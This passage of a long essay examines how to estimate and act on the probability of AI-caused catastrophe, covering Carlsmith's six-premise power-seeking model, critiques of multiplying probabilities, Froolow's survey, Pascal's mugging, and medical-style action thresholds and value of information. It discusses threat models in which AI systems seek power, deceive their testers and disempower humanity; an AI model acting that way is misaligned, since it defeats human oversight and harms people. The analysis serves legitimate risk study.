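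These figures aren't directly comparable with most P(doom) estimates, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and count a loss of human autonomy as doom. A scientific barrier that lasts until 2100 may be quite likely, but one that lasts for millennia is much less likely.

The list of protections may also be incomplete. A fifth one with an even chance of working would cut 6% to 3%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a response to an earlier release of the paper, argues that any such estimate involves uncertainty both about what our options would lead to and about whether we have listed all the possibilities. He also thinks that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should arrive at a higher figure than she might first suggest, because of how the protections are related.

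The case for a few percent therefore has to use what people know about AI. They know that well-funded companies are trying to build systems that surpass human abilities, that nobody can yet verify a trained system's goals, and that a ban would need cooperation between rivals. These facts don't yield a precise number, but they make 0.01% hard to defend. Suppose an optimist would put the risk at 5%, except that she has an argument that would reduce it to zero if it were sound. To get down to 0.01%, she must be 99.8% sure that the argument is sound. Narayanan's argument from slow adoption isn't nearly strong enough to rule out a loss of control with that much confidence.

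### Treating every unknown as a danger

People can also make the reverse mistake of assuming that anything they can't rule out has a substantial probability. *Simple argument that AI poses danger* comes close to making it. It argues that AI will probably change life faster than anything since the dawn of our species, that people find rapid change hard to steer, and that the result could therefore be very bad for humans. The conclusion is only that such a result is *possible*, which is also true of events with a one in a billion chance.

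The history of technology is evidence against a general rule that new inventions are dangerous. If each of Alexander's hundred inventions had carried a 5% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had only a 0.6% chance of surviving them all. At 1% each, the chance would have been 37%. (This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because survivors will always look back on a history without human extinction.) Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of killing everyone therefore needs a reason to think it differs from most of those inventions. One such reason is that AI may outthink people and pursue its own goals.

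Small probabilities can also add up without much evidence behind them. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* is by someone who reaches a low-percentage estimate of the risk by adding up the probabilities of scenarios such as an AI trained toward the wrong goal or a person who builds a destructive system on purpose. He wonders whether he has good arguments for each scenario or is just reluctant to say zero. A person who gives 1% to each of five scenarios because 1% feels like the smallest respectable number will end up with a total near 5% that reflects her habits more than the actual risk.

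Yarrow Bouchard made a similar point in a comment on Chappell's post. About 1.2 billion people believe in Hinduism, including far more professors than believe in near-term superintelligence, and the stakes would be large if it were true. Bouchard asked whether everyone should therefore give it a probability above 1%. Mathers answered that superintelligence, unlike most supernatural claims, doesn't conflict with known physics, and that organisations with a record of striking advances are trying to build it. The argument needs this kind of answer, because it gives a reason to take this particular unknown seriously.

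### Priorities between 1% and 99%

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a 2022 LessWrong post, argues that if the risk is at least 1%, it matters little where between 1% and 99% the true figure lies. Its author thinks nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers each have less than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, so even a 1% risk would make AI the most important danger. The author also doubts that the list of worthwhile safety projects would change much within that range, since people need to try as many as they can, and quickly.

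The comparison with other dangers depends on what counts as existential. One respondent suspected that nuclear war looks so unlikely to be existential only because the author doesn't count the collapse of civilisation or the death of 90% of people. The respondent also asked whether the 1% was for ten years or eighty, and whether the real figure might be closer to 0.1%. The author agreed that the order of magnitude matters, and said the claim was about precision beyond that.

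The author also claimed that lowering P(doom) from 10% to 1%, or from 99% to 90%, makes the expected value of the future ten times greater. This is true only of the second change, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, which increases the expected value by a tenth. But both changes add nine percentage points to the chance of survival, so they are equally valuable, as the argument requires.

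Real projects don't always reduce a low risk and a high risk by the same number of percentage points, though. If the risk is 1%, no project can remove more than one point, whereas at 50% a good one might remove ten. The post is therefore convincing that people should work on AI risk, but less convincing about how much they should give up for it. Carl Shulman, who works on setting priorities, replied that he would choose credible estimates of the risk over billions of dollars for reducing it. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* takes a middle view, arguing that a medium-sized risk already demands a serious response, and that disputes between people with medium and very high estimates matter mostly because they reveal different models of AI.

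### A pause at 5%

This position is hardest to defend when the action has serious downsides. In *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a short post from 2024, Lukas Gloor objects to critics who think that only a risk above 50% could justify pausing frontier AI research. His argument doesn't rely on his own estimate of 70%. Even if the risk were only 5%, he thinks a five-year pause would clearly be good if people had a robust argument that it would cut the risk to 4%, despite the deaths in those years that AI might have prevented.

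If only people alive today count, a five-year pause that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would not clearly be worth it. With eight billion people alive, the pause would save 80 million lives in expectation. But about 60 million people die each year, or 300 million in five years, so the pause would lead to more deaths than it prevented if AI would otherwise have prevented more than about a quarter of those 300 million. Few people expect that much from AI so soon, and the case for a pause is far stronger if future generations also count. Economists have built models of this trade-off.

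In Gloor's example, the estimate that matters most is how much a pause would change the risk. The benefit is the one-point reduction, and the 5% figure only limits how large that reduction can be. A pause might instead raise the risk to 6% by letting a less careful developer take the lead. Someone who knew the risk exactly, but not whether a pause would raise or lower it, still couldn't tell whether to support one. Gloor calls this the key question, and he thinks critics should compare continuing with the best pause people could realistically get.

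A modest risk may be enough to justify a pause in AI development, but people still need to understand what the pause would do. That may take less theory than predicting a superintelligence's goals. It does require knowing how quickly safety research progresses and how rival countries would react, and nobody has a mature theory of those either.

A commenter worried that calling for a pause too early could backfire. He imagined that a huge campaign to stop the release of GPT-5 on existential-risk grounds failed and nothing terrible happened. If the same thing happened with the next two models, he thought, people would laugh at the idea of a pause by the time a dangerous system appeared. He would wait for signs of imminent danger, even at a risk of 5%. Gloor agreed that timing is important. The objection is strongest against campaigns that predict disaster from a particular model. Advocates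 could avoid much of the problem by preparing the means to pause and stating in advance what would trigger a pause.

### Pascal's mugging

Critics often say that arguments from small probabilities and huge stakes could justify any demand. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. You don't believe him, but he can keep promising more until even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to make paying worthwhile. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, compares arguments for AI doom to the mugger's offer. He notes that if everyone gave in to such demands, con artists would end up with nearly all the world's resources.

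Price grants that his principle could lead to this if people applied it to any claim of disaster, however improbable. He thinks the objection has little relevance to AI, because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. Chappell would consider a mugger's promise proportionately less likely to be true the larger it was, but he finds the large stakes of existential risk much more credible.

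*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds that people routinely act on one-in-a-million risks. Its example is airline pilots, who keep practising for emergencies that most of them will never face. Engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million flights, and a pilot who skipped some of the training would probably come to no harm, but nobody thinks that diligent pilots have fallen for Pascal's mugging.

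These replies address the claim that the catastrophe is too improbable to consider. But a person can think the catastrophe quite likely and still have almost no chance of preventing it. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that God will flip at the end of time. Heads sends everyone to heaven and tails sends everyone to hell. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet, and you think there is a minute chance that he can. He argues that this can't be a Pascal's mugging because hell has a 50% probability. It still is one, because giving him your wallet will almost certainly make no difference.

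Thornley concludes that a high P(doom) isn't enough to answer the objection, and that people must also show that their own actions have a reasonable chance of averting doom. He thinks they do, because he reckons that most of his readers are at most about four steps from a president or the head of an AI company and could influence that person through intermediaries. That makes their chances far better than the stranger's, though he doesn't estimate them.

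*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates, in one of its models, that one more person who makes a career of AI safety lowers existential risk by 49 in a million, or about 1 in 20,000. Its author calls the models extremely naive and assumes that the total risk is above 20%. If the field could remove only a tenth as much risk as the author assumes, the figure would presumably fall to about 5 in a million. That is still above the level at which airlines take precautions, but a career is a much bigger commitment than a training session.

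Several commenters on Thornley's post distinguished an individual's choice from a society's. The US government could clearly change the risk noticeably, so Thornley's problem hardly applies to it. Another commenter argued that if ten thousand people each have a tiny effect but together lower the risk substantially, it would be absurd for each to refuse to act because their own effect is tiny.

This works if the contributions accumulate, as they might when many engineers each remove a few flaws from a system, but not if they all depend on the same long shot. Ten thousand people who give the stranger their wallets are no more likely to save anyone than one person is, because the stranger is either honest with all of them or with none. Fergusq's other objection to Chappell was of this kind. He argued that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet, and if he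 were right, more researchers would hardly help. To answer him, safety researchers have to show that what they learn from today's systems will apply to much more capable ones.

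## How much understanding each probability demands

Someone who begins at even odds needs as much evidence to lower their estimate of the risk to 5% as to raise it to 95%. People who would act on a modest probability assume that 5% takes less understanding to justify than 95%, which is true for someone who begins with a low estimate.

### Evidence and starting points

Suppose someone starts with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe. To reach 5%, she needs evidence that is about 53 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise, which is about 5.7 bits on the log-odds scale. To reach 95%, she needs evidence that is about 19,000 times as probable, or about 14.2 bits.

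| Starting estimate | Evidence needed to reach 5% | Evidence needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.7 bits for doom | 14.2 bits for doom |
| 1% | 2.4 bits for doom | 10.9 bits for doom |
| 10% | 1.1 bits against | 7.4 bits for doom |
| 50% | 4.2 bits against | 4.2 bits for doom |
| 90% | 7.4 bits against | 1.1 bits for doom |

Bits measure evidence, and people can have strong evidence about things they barely understand. A patient can learn from a blood test that she is ill without knowing any biochemistry, because doctors have checked the test on thousands of patients. Nobody can check arguments about superintelligence that way. Their strength depends on how often equally convincing arguments turn out to be wrong, which is hard to judge without understanding the subject.

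If an argument this convincing would turn up in only 1 in 100 cases where its conclusion was false, it would provide at most 6.6 bits of evidence. That could take someone from 0.1% to about 9%, which is above 5% but far below 95%. Reaching 95% would require an argument that misled people in only 1 in 19,000 such cases, and hardly any argument about the future is that reliable. Someone who started at 50% could reach 99% with the 1-in-100 argument. The final estimate therefore depends heavily on what justifies the starting probability.

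Low starting points usually come from the historical record. Scott Alexander considers a hundred major inventions, none of which killed everyone. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of trials, then divides the first by the second. This gives the next invention a 1 in 102 chance of killing everyone, or about 1%. Under the same rule, a starting point of 0.1% would require about a thousand harmless inventions.

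Some people think the natural starting point is much higher. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% risk estimate implies about 95% confidence that there will be no such disaster, which the commenter found far too confident. The commenter thinks one would naively expect disaster if nothing surprising happens. Even Bentham's Bulldog, who is fairly optimistic, finds that the risk looks higher when he considers it abstractly. He asks whether nearly all worlds would survive if their inhabitants built things much smarter than themselves that could easily outcompete them, and he thinks the answer might plausibly be no.

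These starting points differ mostly in how much evidence they already include. The record of inventions includes nothing specific to AI, so someone who starts there still has to account for the possibility that AI will outthink people, which could be worth several bits of evidence. Someone who starts by imagining worlds with superior machines has already counted that evidence and shouldn't count it again. If both count all the evidence once, they should reach similar estimates, though nobody knows how many bits the possibility of superior machines is worth.

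The record of inventions is a better starting point because people can examine actual cases, but the adjustment for AI may matter more than the record. A starting point of 50% also needs a reason, and ignorance isn't enough, because the probability people assign from ignorance depends on how they divide up the question.

### Trust in a theory

Another way to reach an estimate is to combine a theory's answer with a fallback, which is the probability someone would give if the theory were wrong:

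estimate = trust in the theory × the theory's figure + (1 − trust in the theory) × the fallback

Suppose the theory puts the risk at 99% and the fallback estimate is 1%. Her estimate passes 5% once she gives the theory about a 4% chance of being right. To reach 90%, she has to be about 91% sure the theory is right.

| Fallback if the theory is wrong | Trust needed to pass 5% | Trust needed to reach 90% |
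|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 91% |
| 10% | None | 90% |
| 50% | None | 82% |

The first row is probably the best support for the view that a modest estimate takes less understanding. Someone can give a theory a 4% chance of being right without thinking it has passed any demanding test, as long as she thinks she can't confidently rule it out. Being 91% sure takes much more, and Ngo doubts that Yudkowsky's theory warrants that much confidence.

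With a fallback of 50%, her estimate is above 5% even if she has no trust in the theory. But she still has to be about 82% sure of the theory to reach 90%, so she needs a well-supported theory even with a pessimistic fallback. That fallback also makes a low estimate hard to justify. An optimist with the same fallback and a theory that puts the risk at 1% would have to be about 92% sure of that theory to bring her estimate down to 5%.

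Doubt also affects estimates that are already extreme. Bentham's Bulldog imagines someone who puts the risk at 1%, then comes to think there is a 2% chance that the right figure is 30% and an 8% chance that it is zero. Her estimate rises to 1.5%, although she thinks good news is four times as likely as bad news, because the good news would lower her estimate by only one percentage point and the bad news would raise it by 29. For someone at 99%, nearly any doubt will lower the estimate.

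### Carlsmith's six premises

Forecasters who don't rely on a single theory often divide the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply the probabilities. Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and first made public in 2021.

He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people. He estimates the probability of a catastrophe by 2070.

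| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that would seek power against people's wishes are much easier to build than safe ones, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
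| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios in which AI systems seek power but one of the premises is false.

The two 40% estimates lower the result the most. On the third premise, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. He was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems unless the system deceived its testers.

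On the fifth, he thought a disaster on the scale of six Hurricane Katrinas might lead governments to bring the technology under control, as nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. His example on the other side was climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

None of these judgements requires a theory that predicts what a particular system will want, but they are very rough. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He worried that his picture was "a very specific way things could go", because such forecasts tend to be wrong. He also worried that most people he discussed it with were already concerned about AI. His report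 supports the claim that the risk is substantial much better than it supports any exact figure.

The result also depends heavily on the 2070 date. The first two premises concern whether people can and want to build these systems by then, and without those two, the probabilities of the remaining premises multiply to about 10%. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't explain there which premises had changed.

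### The estimate of 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog reached his 2.6% in a similar way, but without a deadline. He lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the others haven't worked:

- a 10% chance that people never build superintelligent agents;
- a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough;
- a 70% chance that better alignment methods work if ordinary training doesn't;
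- a 60% chance that people shut the technology down after a near miss;
- a 20% chance that misaligned AI couldn't disempower everyone anyway.

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. He is optimistic about better methods partly because researchers can run the same model in the same situation many times to see what changes its behaviour, and because he expects years in which AI can help with the research.

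These are sensible reasons for hope, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a 70% chance from a 50% chance. If the three middle figures were 50%, 50% and 40%, the result would be about 11%.

Bentham's Bulldog feels some pressure to raise his own estimate. Carl Shulman's is 20%, and Bentham's Bulldog wonders whether he can be confident at 10 to 1 that this is unreasonable. If he gave Shulman's figure a 1 in 11 chance of being right and otherwise kept his own, he would arrive at about 4.2%. He replies that many of the steps are considerably uncertain even when he takes an outside view of each, so he would still end up near 2.6%. His critics object to this way of handling uncertainty.

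### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give every step a probability near 50%. The final estimate then depends mostly on the number of steps. At 50% each, three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these figures, and Soares suspects that it comes mainly from the method.

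Carlsmith had also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. Soares gave those three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he then quickly estimated the original six, he got 69%. Using six premises instead of three seems to have lowered his answer slightly, even though he was watching for this effect.

Harms makes a related objection in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He cites Yudkowsky's account of the "multiple stage fallacy", which combines three mistakes. People don't raise the probabilities of later steps enough after assuming the earlier ones have happened, they leave out other routes to the same result, and they give too many middling probabilities.

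Harms divides the next century into years to show why an outside view of each step can mislead. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI each year, because that feels about right, gets a 63% chance of doom by the end of the century. Dividing up the question makes the risk look higher here because survival is now the outcome that requires every step to go well.

Bentham's Bulldog replied that he had assumed at each stage that the earlier protections had failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake: they forget to multiply probabilities, and so overestimate stories that need many things to go wrong. Carlsmith agreed that some claims have several parts whose probabilities should be multiplied, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thought the AI argument needs at least three parts,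 since people have to build the AI, alignment has to be hard, and people have to fail at it.

Both sides accept that the probabilities should reflect how the steps are connected. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a dangerous world, where each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening, or a safe one, where each has a 10% chance. If we don't know which world we live in, each step has a 50% chance. A forecaster who multiplies the six 50% figures together gets 1.6%, but the true chance that all six steps happen is about 27%.

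She could have reached the right answer by multiplying. If the first step happens, she is probably in the dangerous world, so she should give the second step 82%, the third 89% and the rest about 90%. Instead, she gave every step 50%. Soares thinks the statistician Nate Silver made the same mistake when he divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages. A candidate who gets through the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so he is likely to get through the later ones.

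Carlsmith accepts this, and thinks a good argument should include any such common cause as a separate premise. He suggested that for AI it might be very rapid progress, general incompetence in government, or Yudkowsky being right about AI in general. The probability of the last again depends on how much the forecaster trusts a theory. If she gave the dangerous world a 10% chance instead of 50%, it would still contribute about 5% to the total, but she would need to be much surer of it to get a high estimate.

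Harms's complaint about missing routes is partly right. The 2.6% leaves out people misusing AI, for example, which Bentham's Bulldog counts separately. Harms also worries about a single rogue system that holds humanity hostage, and about people gradually losing power to AI systems that outcompete them. But Carlsmith's premises cover more than they might seem to, because nearly any story in which AI seizes power involves great damage and disempowerment. He doubted that the scenarios he left out made up more than half of the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI.

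An estimate also depends on which outcome the forecaster divides into steps. Soares imagines a forecaster who thinks survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. If she gives these 50%, 75% and 60%, her estimate of humanity's chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly require all three, since people might, for example, solve an easy problem in less than twenty years.

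Similarly, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland would consider how people might reach a situation in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, whereas Carlsmith's report considers how they might avoid one. Reaching that situation is harder, because people who stop one dangerous system may soon have to deal with another.

These objections show that a low product is weak evidence of a low risk, but they don't show that the risk is high. To get 77%, Soares still needs good reasons to think that alignment will almost certainly be hard and that people will almost certainly fail.

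### Froolow's low-risk worlds

In 2022, a health economist who writes as Froolow studied what happens when forecasters are unsure about the probability of each step. Froolow asked 42 readers of forums where people discuss AI risk to estimate probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's steps, assuming that someone builds human-level AI. The survey covered only catastrophes from AI that escapes human control.

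Froolow then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or higher. Froolow treated each result as a world we might live in and concluded that we probably live in one where the risk is low.

The results bunch at the low end because low answers affect a product more than high ones do. Six answers of 60% multiply to about 4.7%. Replacing one of them with 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, but replacing it with 100% raises it only to 7.8%.

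Froolow's best-known figure, about 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by averaging the log-odds and converting the result back into a probability. The ordinary average was about 9.7%. People often use the geometric mean of the odds to combine experts' forecasts because it takes account of the large difference between, say, 99% and 99.99%.

Critics objected that the geometric mean of the odds is the wrong way to average risk across worlds we might live in. Suppose you are equally likely to be in a world where the risk is 1% or one where it is 49%. Your overall risk is 25%, and if a thousand people were independently in your position, about 250 of them would suffer the disaster. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%. In Froolow's own results, the risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated worlds, and those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the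 overall risk, more than the supposed total of 1.6%.

Froolow still slightly preferred the geometric mean, but thought that any single average was less informative than the full range of results. To illustrate, Froolow imagined a house in an area where a bad electrician had wired some of the homes. The average risk of fire might be 10% a year, but each house has either a 50% risk or a 1% risk, and the owner would like to know which.

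That is a good reason to look at the range, but the survey can't show that AI risk resembles the house. Two respondents might both say 50% for different reasons. One thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin toss that hasn't happened yet. The other thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible, and doesn't know which. Only the second believes that we already live in either a safe world or a dangerous one. The simulation may also count disagreement among respondents as a difference between worlds.

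Mixing answers from different people also loses any tendency for someone who is pessimistic about one step to be pessimistic about others. When Froolow multiplied each person's own answers instead, the ordinary average rose from about 9.7% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. Outliers affected the geometric mean even more. It rose to about 7% after Froolow removed extreme answers, including the lowest tenth for each step.

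The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world therefore takes more understanding than an overall estimate of about 10%. A forecaster can give the overall estimate without deciding whether her doubt is about how hard alignment is or about what people will do. But to say that most possible worlds are safe, she has to know which facts make a world safe and how likely those facts are.

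## What makes an estimate relevant to a decision

Some precautions are worth taking whether the world is safe or dangerous, so a person may know what to do without knowing which it is. Other precautions make sense only if the world is dangerous. Whether the difference between a 5% and a 90% estimate of the risk matters therefore depends on the options a person is choosing between.

### The action threshold

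Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody takes a certain precaution, and *r* the share of that risk the precaution would remove. *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* is the cost of the precaution, in the same units. The precaution lowers the expected loss by *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the lowest risk at which the precaution pays for itself, which is the action threshold:

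p* = C/(rL)

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a precaution would remove a fifth of the risk, so that *r* × *L* is 200. If the precaution costs 2 units, the threshold is 1%. If it costs 100, the threshold is 50%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 90% should both take the precaution when it costs 2 units, so their disagreement affects the decision only when it costs 100.

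Doctors use the same rule when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer with introducing it to medicine in 1975. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they extended it to cases where the doctor can also order a test. They derived two thresholds, and advised doctors to do nothing below the lower one, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only in between.

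*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the original treatment threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. If the treatment costs *C* either way, *H* equals *C* and *B* equals *rL* − *C*, so the threshold simplifies to *C*/(*rL*).

They also add a term for how heavily the patient weighs harm from the treatment against harm from the disease. Two people who agree about the risk can therefore have good reasons to choose differently. A legislator who weighs the cost of a restriction twice as heavily as her colleague does would have a threshold of 100% for the costly precaution above, so no estimate of the risk could persuade her.

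Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the loss. People could easily do this with AI. Suppose someone sets *p* to 11%, the chance of a takeover that kills most people, then halves *L* because only half of the takeovers she imagines would kill most people. The 11% already includes that adjustment, so halving *L* makes her threshold twice as high as it should be.

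How sure doctors want to be before treating a disease depends a lot on the burden of the treatment. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be nearly certain before they give chemotherapy to a patient with a suspicious lesion in the lung.

The amount of evidence that people need about AI varies in the same way. Someone who starts with an estimate of 1%, based on the record of past inventions, is already at the threshold for the cheap precaution but needs 6.6 bits of evidence to reach the threshold for the costly one.

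### When finding out is worth the cost

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Robert Schlaifer's 1959 work for the usual measure, which applies to people who care only about the average result.

Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 90%, and a research project could find out which. If the precaution costs 2 units, people should take it in either case, so the project's result would not change their decision.

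If the precaution costs 100 units, learning the answer is worth a lot. Without the answer, the overall risk estimate is 47.5%, so the precaution would prevent an expected loss of 95 units, and people should turn the precaution down. If they learned that the risk was 90%, they would take the precaution and gain 180 − 100 = 80 units. If they learned that it was 5%, they would still turn the precaution down and gain nothing. The two answers are equally likely, so learning which is true is worth 40 units on average.

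| Cost of the precaution | Action threshold | Best choice at 47.5% | Value of learning whether the risk is 5% or 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | Take it | 0 |
| 20 | 10% | Take it | 5 |
| 60 | 30% | Take it | 25 |
| 100 | 50% | Turn it down | 40 |
| 190 | 95% | Turn it down | 0 |

Better information about the risk is most valuable when the present estimate is close to the threshold at which a precaution becomes justified. It has no value for the most burdensome precaution, because even a 90% risk wouldn't justify it. So precautions that impose little burden require little theory, and more burdensome ones may require a lot, but only if the theory could move someone's estimate across the threshold.

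It also matters whether an estimate is stable. Suppose two people both estimate the risk at 47.5%, one by averaging 5% and 90%, and the other because they think the outcome is pure chance. They should make the same choice today, but only the first should pay for research, since the second doesn't expect to learn anything from it.

Real research is rarely conclusive. If the project gave the right answer only 80% of the time, a report of high risk would raise the estimate to 73%, and the project would be worth 23 units instead of 40. If it were right only 52% of the time, a report of high risk would leave the estimate below 50%, so the project would change nobody's choice and be worth nothing.

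Gathering information can also do harm. Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, considers a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. If there is a clot, treatment lowers the chance of death from 10% to 2%. If there isn't, treatment causes fatal bleeding in 1% of cases. Treatment is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a clot is above 11.1%. An X-ray of the veins would show whether there is a clot, but Habbema assumes that it kills 0.2% of patients, so he recommends it only when the chance of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%.

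The equivalent harm for AI is mostly delay, because people remain exposed to the risk while a government waits for better evidence. AI also has no test like the X-ray, which tells the doctor for certain whether the patient has a clot. Researchers can change an estimate of the risk, but they can't find out in advance whether the catastrophe will happen.

### Englander's procedure

Aryeh Englander was writing a dissertation on how to calculate p(doom) when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted him in *p(doom)*. Englander said that people care about the number only because of the decisions it affects, since those with a higher estimate will usually make larger sacrifices to lower the risk. In a comment under the essay, he set out a procedure with five steps:

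1. Decide roughly which levels of risk would change the decision.
2. Find a plausible range for the risk, using data, models and expert judgement.
3. Ask whether more analysis could change the decision, and stop if it couldn't.
4. If it could, break the question into smaller ones that are easier to answer.
5. Repeat this for each smaller question until more analysis isn't worth the effort.

If a decision would change only when P(doom) crosses 10% or 90%, and every plausible estimate lies between those thresholds, there is no reason to refine the estimate further. People who argue about P(doom) usually start estimating without first finding the thresholds that matter to a decision, so they have no way to tell when their estimate is good enough.

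Carlsmith's six premises, which multiply to about 5%, show how the later steps could work. Suppose the decision would change at 10%. If Carlsmith became certain of the third premise, that dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones, his result would rise to about 13%. The same is true of the fifth, that the damage grows until nearly all of humanity loses power. Certainty about any one of the other four would leave the result below 8%. A researcher who can study only one premise should therefore choose the third or the fifth. (Certainty about both the first and the fourth would also take the result past 10%, so checking one premise at a time is only a start.)

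Breaking up the question also lets different people answer different parts. Englander suggests asking machine learning researchers about the technology and economists about the economics. He also looks for cases where an expert says she would accept one claim if she accepted another, because that shows which claim to investigate. But he admits it is hard to divide the question without leaving out something major. He worked on a project that tried to map every part of the question, and its 147-page report was still incomplete when the team published it.

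Englander considers the first step much harder than it sounds, and he was still working through the literature on how to set the thresholds. One reason may be that the threshold in the formula depends on *r*, so people can't set it without estimating how much the precaution would help, which may be as hard as estimating the risk itself.

### Budgets, races and how fine an estimate must be

In his reply to *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, Carl Shulman gave two main reasons why he would rather have credible estimates of the risk than billions of dollars to reduce it.

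Organisations use estimates of existential risk to set budgets. Suppose a project would remove a fifth of the risk of losing 1,000 units. The project is worth up to 2 units if the risk is 1%, and up to 100 if it is 50%. Two funders with these estimates might support the same cheap projects, but the one with the 50% estimate should be willing to pay fifty times as much for each, and should also support many projects that the other would reject.

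The second is that the estimate can determine whether an action helps or harms. Shulman's example is whether to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before someone who might misuse it. Suppose that racing lowers the chance that a hostile government gets there first from 30% to 10%, that this outcome would be half as bad as an existential catastrophe, and that racing raises the risk of an accidental catastrophe by half. The benefit of racing is then a tenth of *L*, and the harm is half of *p* × *L*, so racing helps only if the accident risk *p* is below 20%. These numbers are invented, but any action that reduces one danger while increasing another will have a similar threshold.

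The post's author replied that knowing the risk is above 1% is enough to work out which actions help, and that in a perfect world a risk that high would make researchers, companies and governments very cautious. In the race example, though, a government that put the accident risk at 2% would be right to race if it cared only about expected losses. Shulman seems right about decisions of this kind, which include some of the most important ones. Another example he gives is how long companies should delay a release for safety testing.

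He asked for estimates that are broadly credible as well as accurate. The figure of 40 units in the earlier example applies only if whoever learns the answer also decides what to do. If one forecaster knew the true risk but couldn't persuade any government or company, her knowledge would be worth much less.

Mo Putera wasn't satisfied with either side. In *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, he asks how precise an estimate has to be and which actions depend on it. He had found a good answer for forecasts of when AGI will arrive in a post on AI governance, which listed strategies that depend on whether it comes before or after about 2030. People choosing between those strategies don't need to know the exact year. He wanted a similar answer for P(doom), but Shulman had named decisions without saying at what level of risk each one changes.

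In an example with made-up thresholds, Putera suggested that a government might race to AGI if the risk is below 2%, refuse to race if it is above 10%, and treat racing as a last resort in between. He also wondered what followed from Carlsmith raising his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Carlsmith's main conclusion, that the risk is disturbingly large, would have been the same with either number.

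The answer to Putera's question depends on the options being considered. Someone considering precautions with thresholds of 1%, 10% and 50% only needs to know which of four ranges the risk is in, and Carlsmith's revision matters to her because it crosses one of those thresholds. If the choice is how many months to delay a release, any change in the estimate might slightly change the best answer, but small errors do little harm because a delay that is slightly too short is nearly as good as the best one.

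Putera found Froolow's model unusually useful because it came with advice for funders. Froolow recommended that they prepare separate strategies for high-risk and low-risk worlds, instead of one for a middling risk, and spend much more on finding out which world we live in. Froolow also recommended that they spend less on estimating the overall risk and more on specific questions, such as whether people could stop an AI that already had substantial resources.

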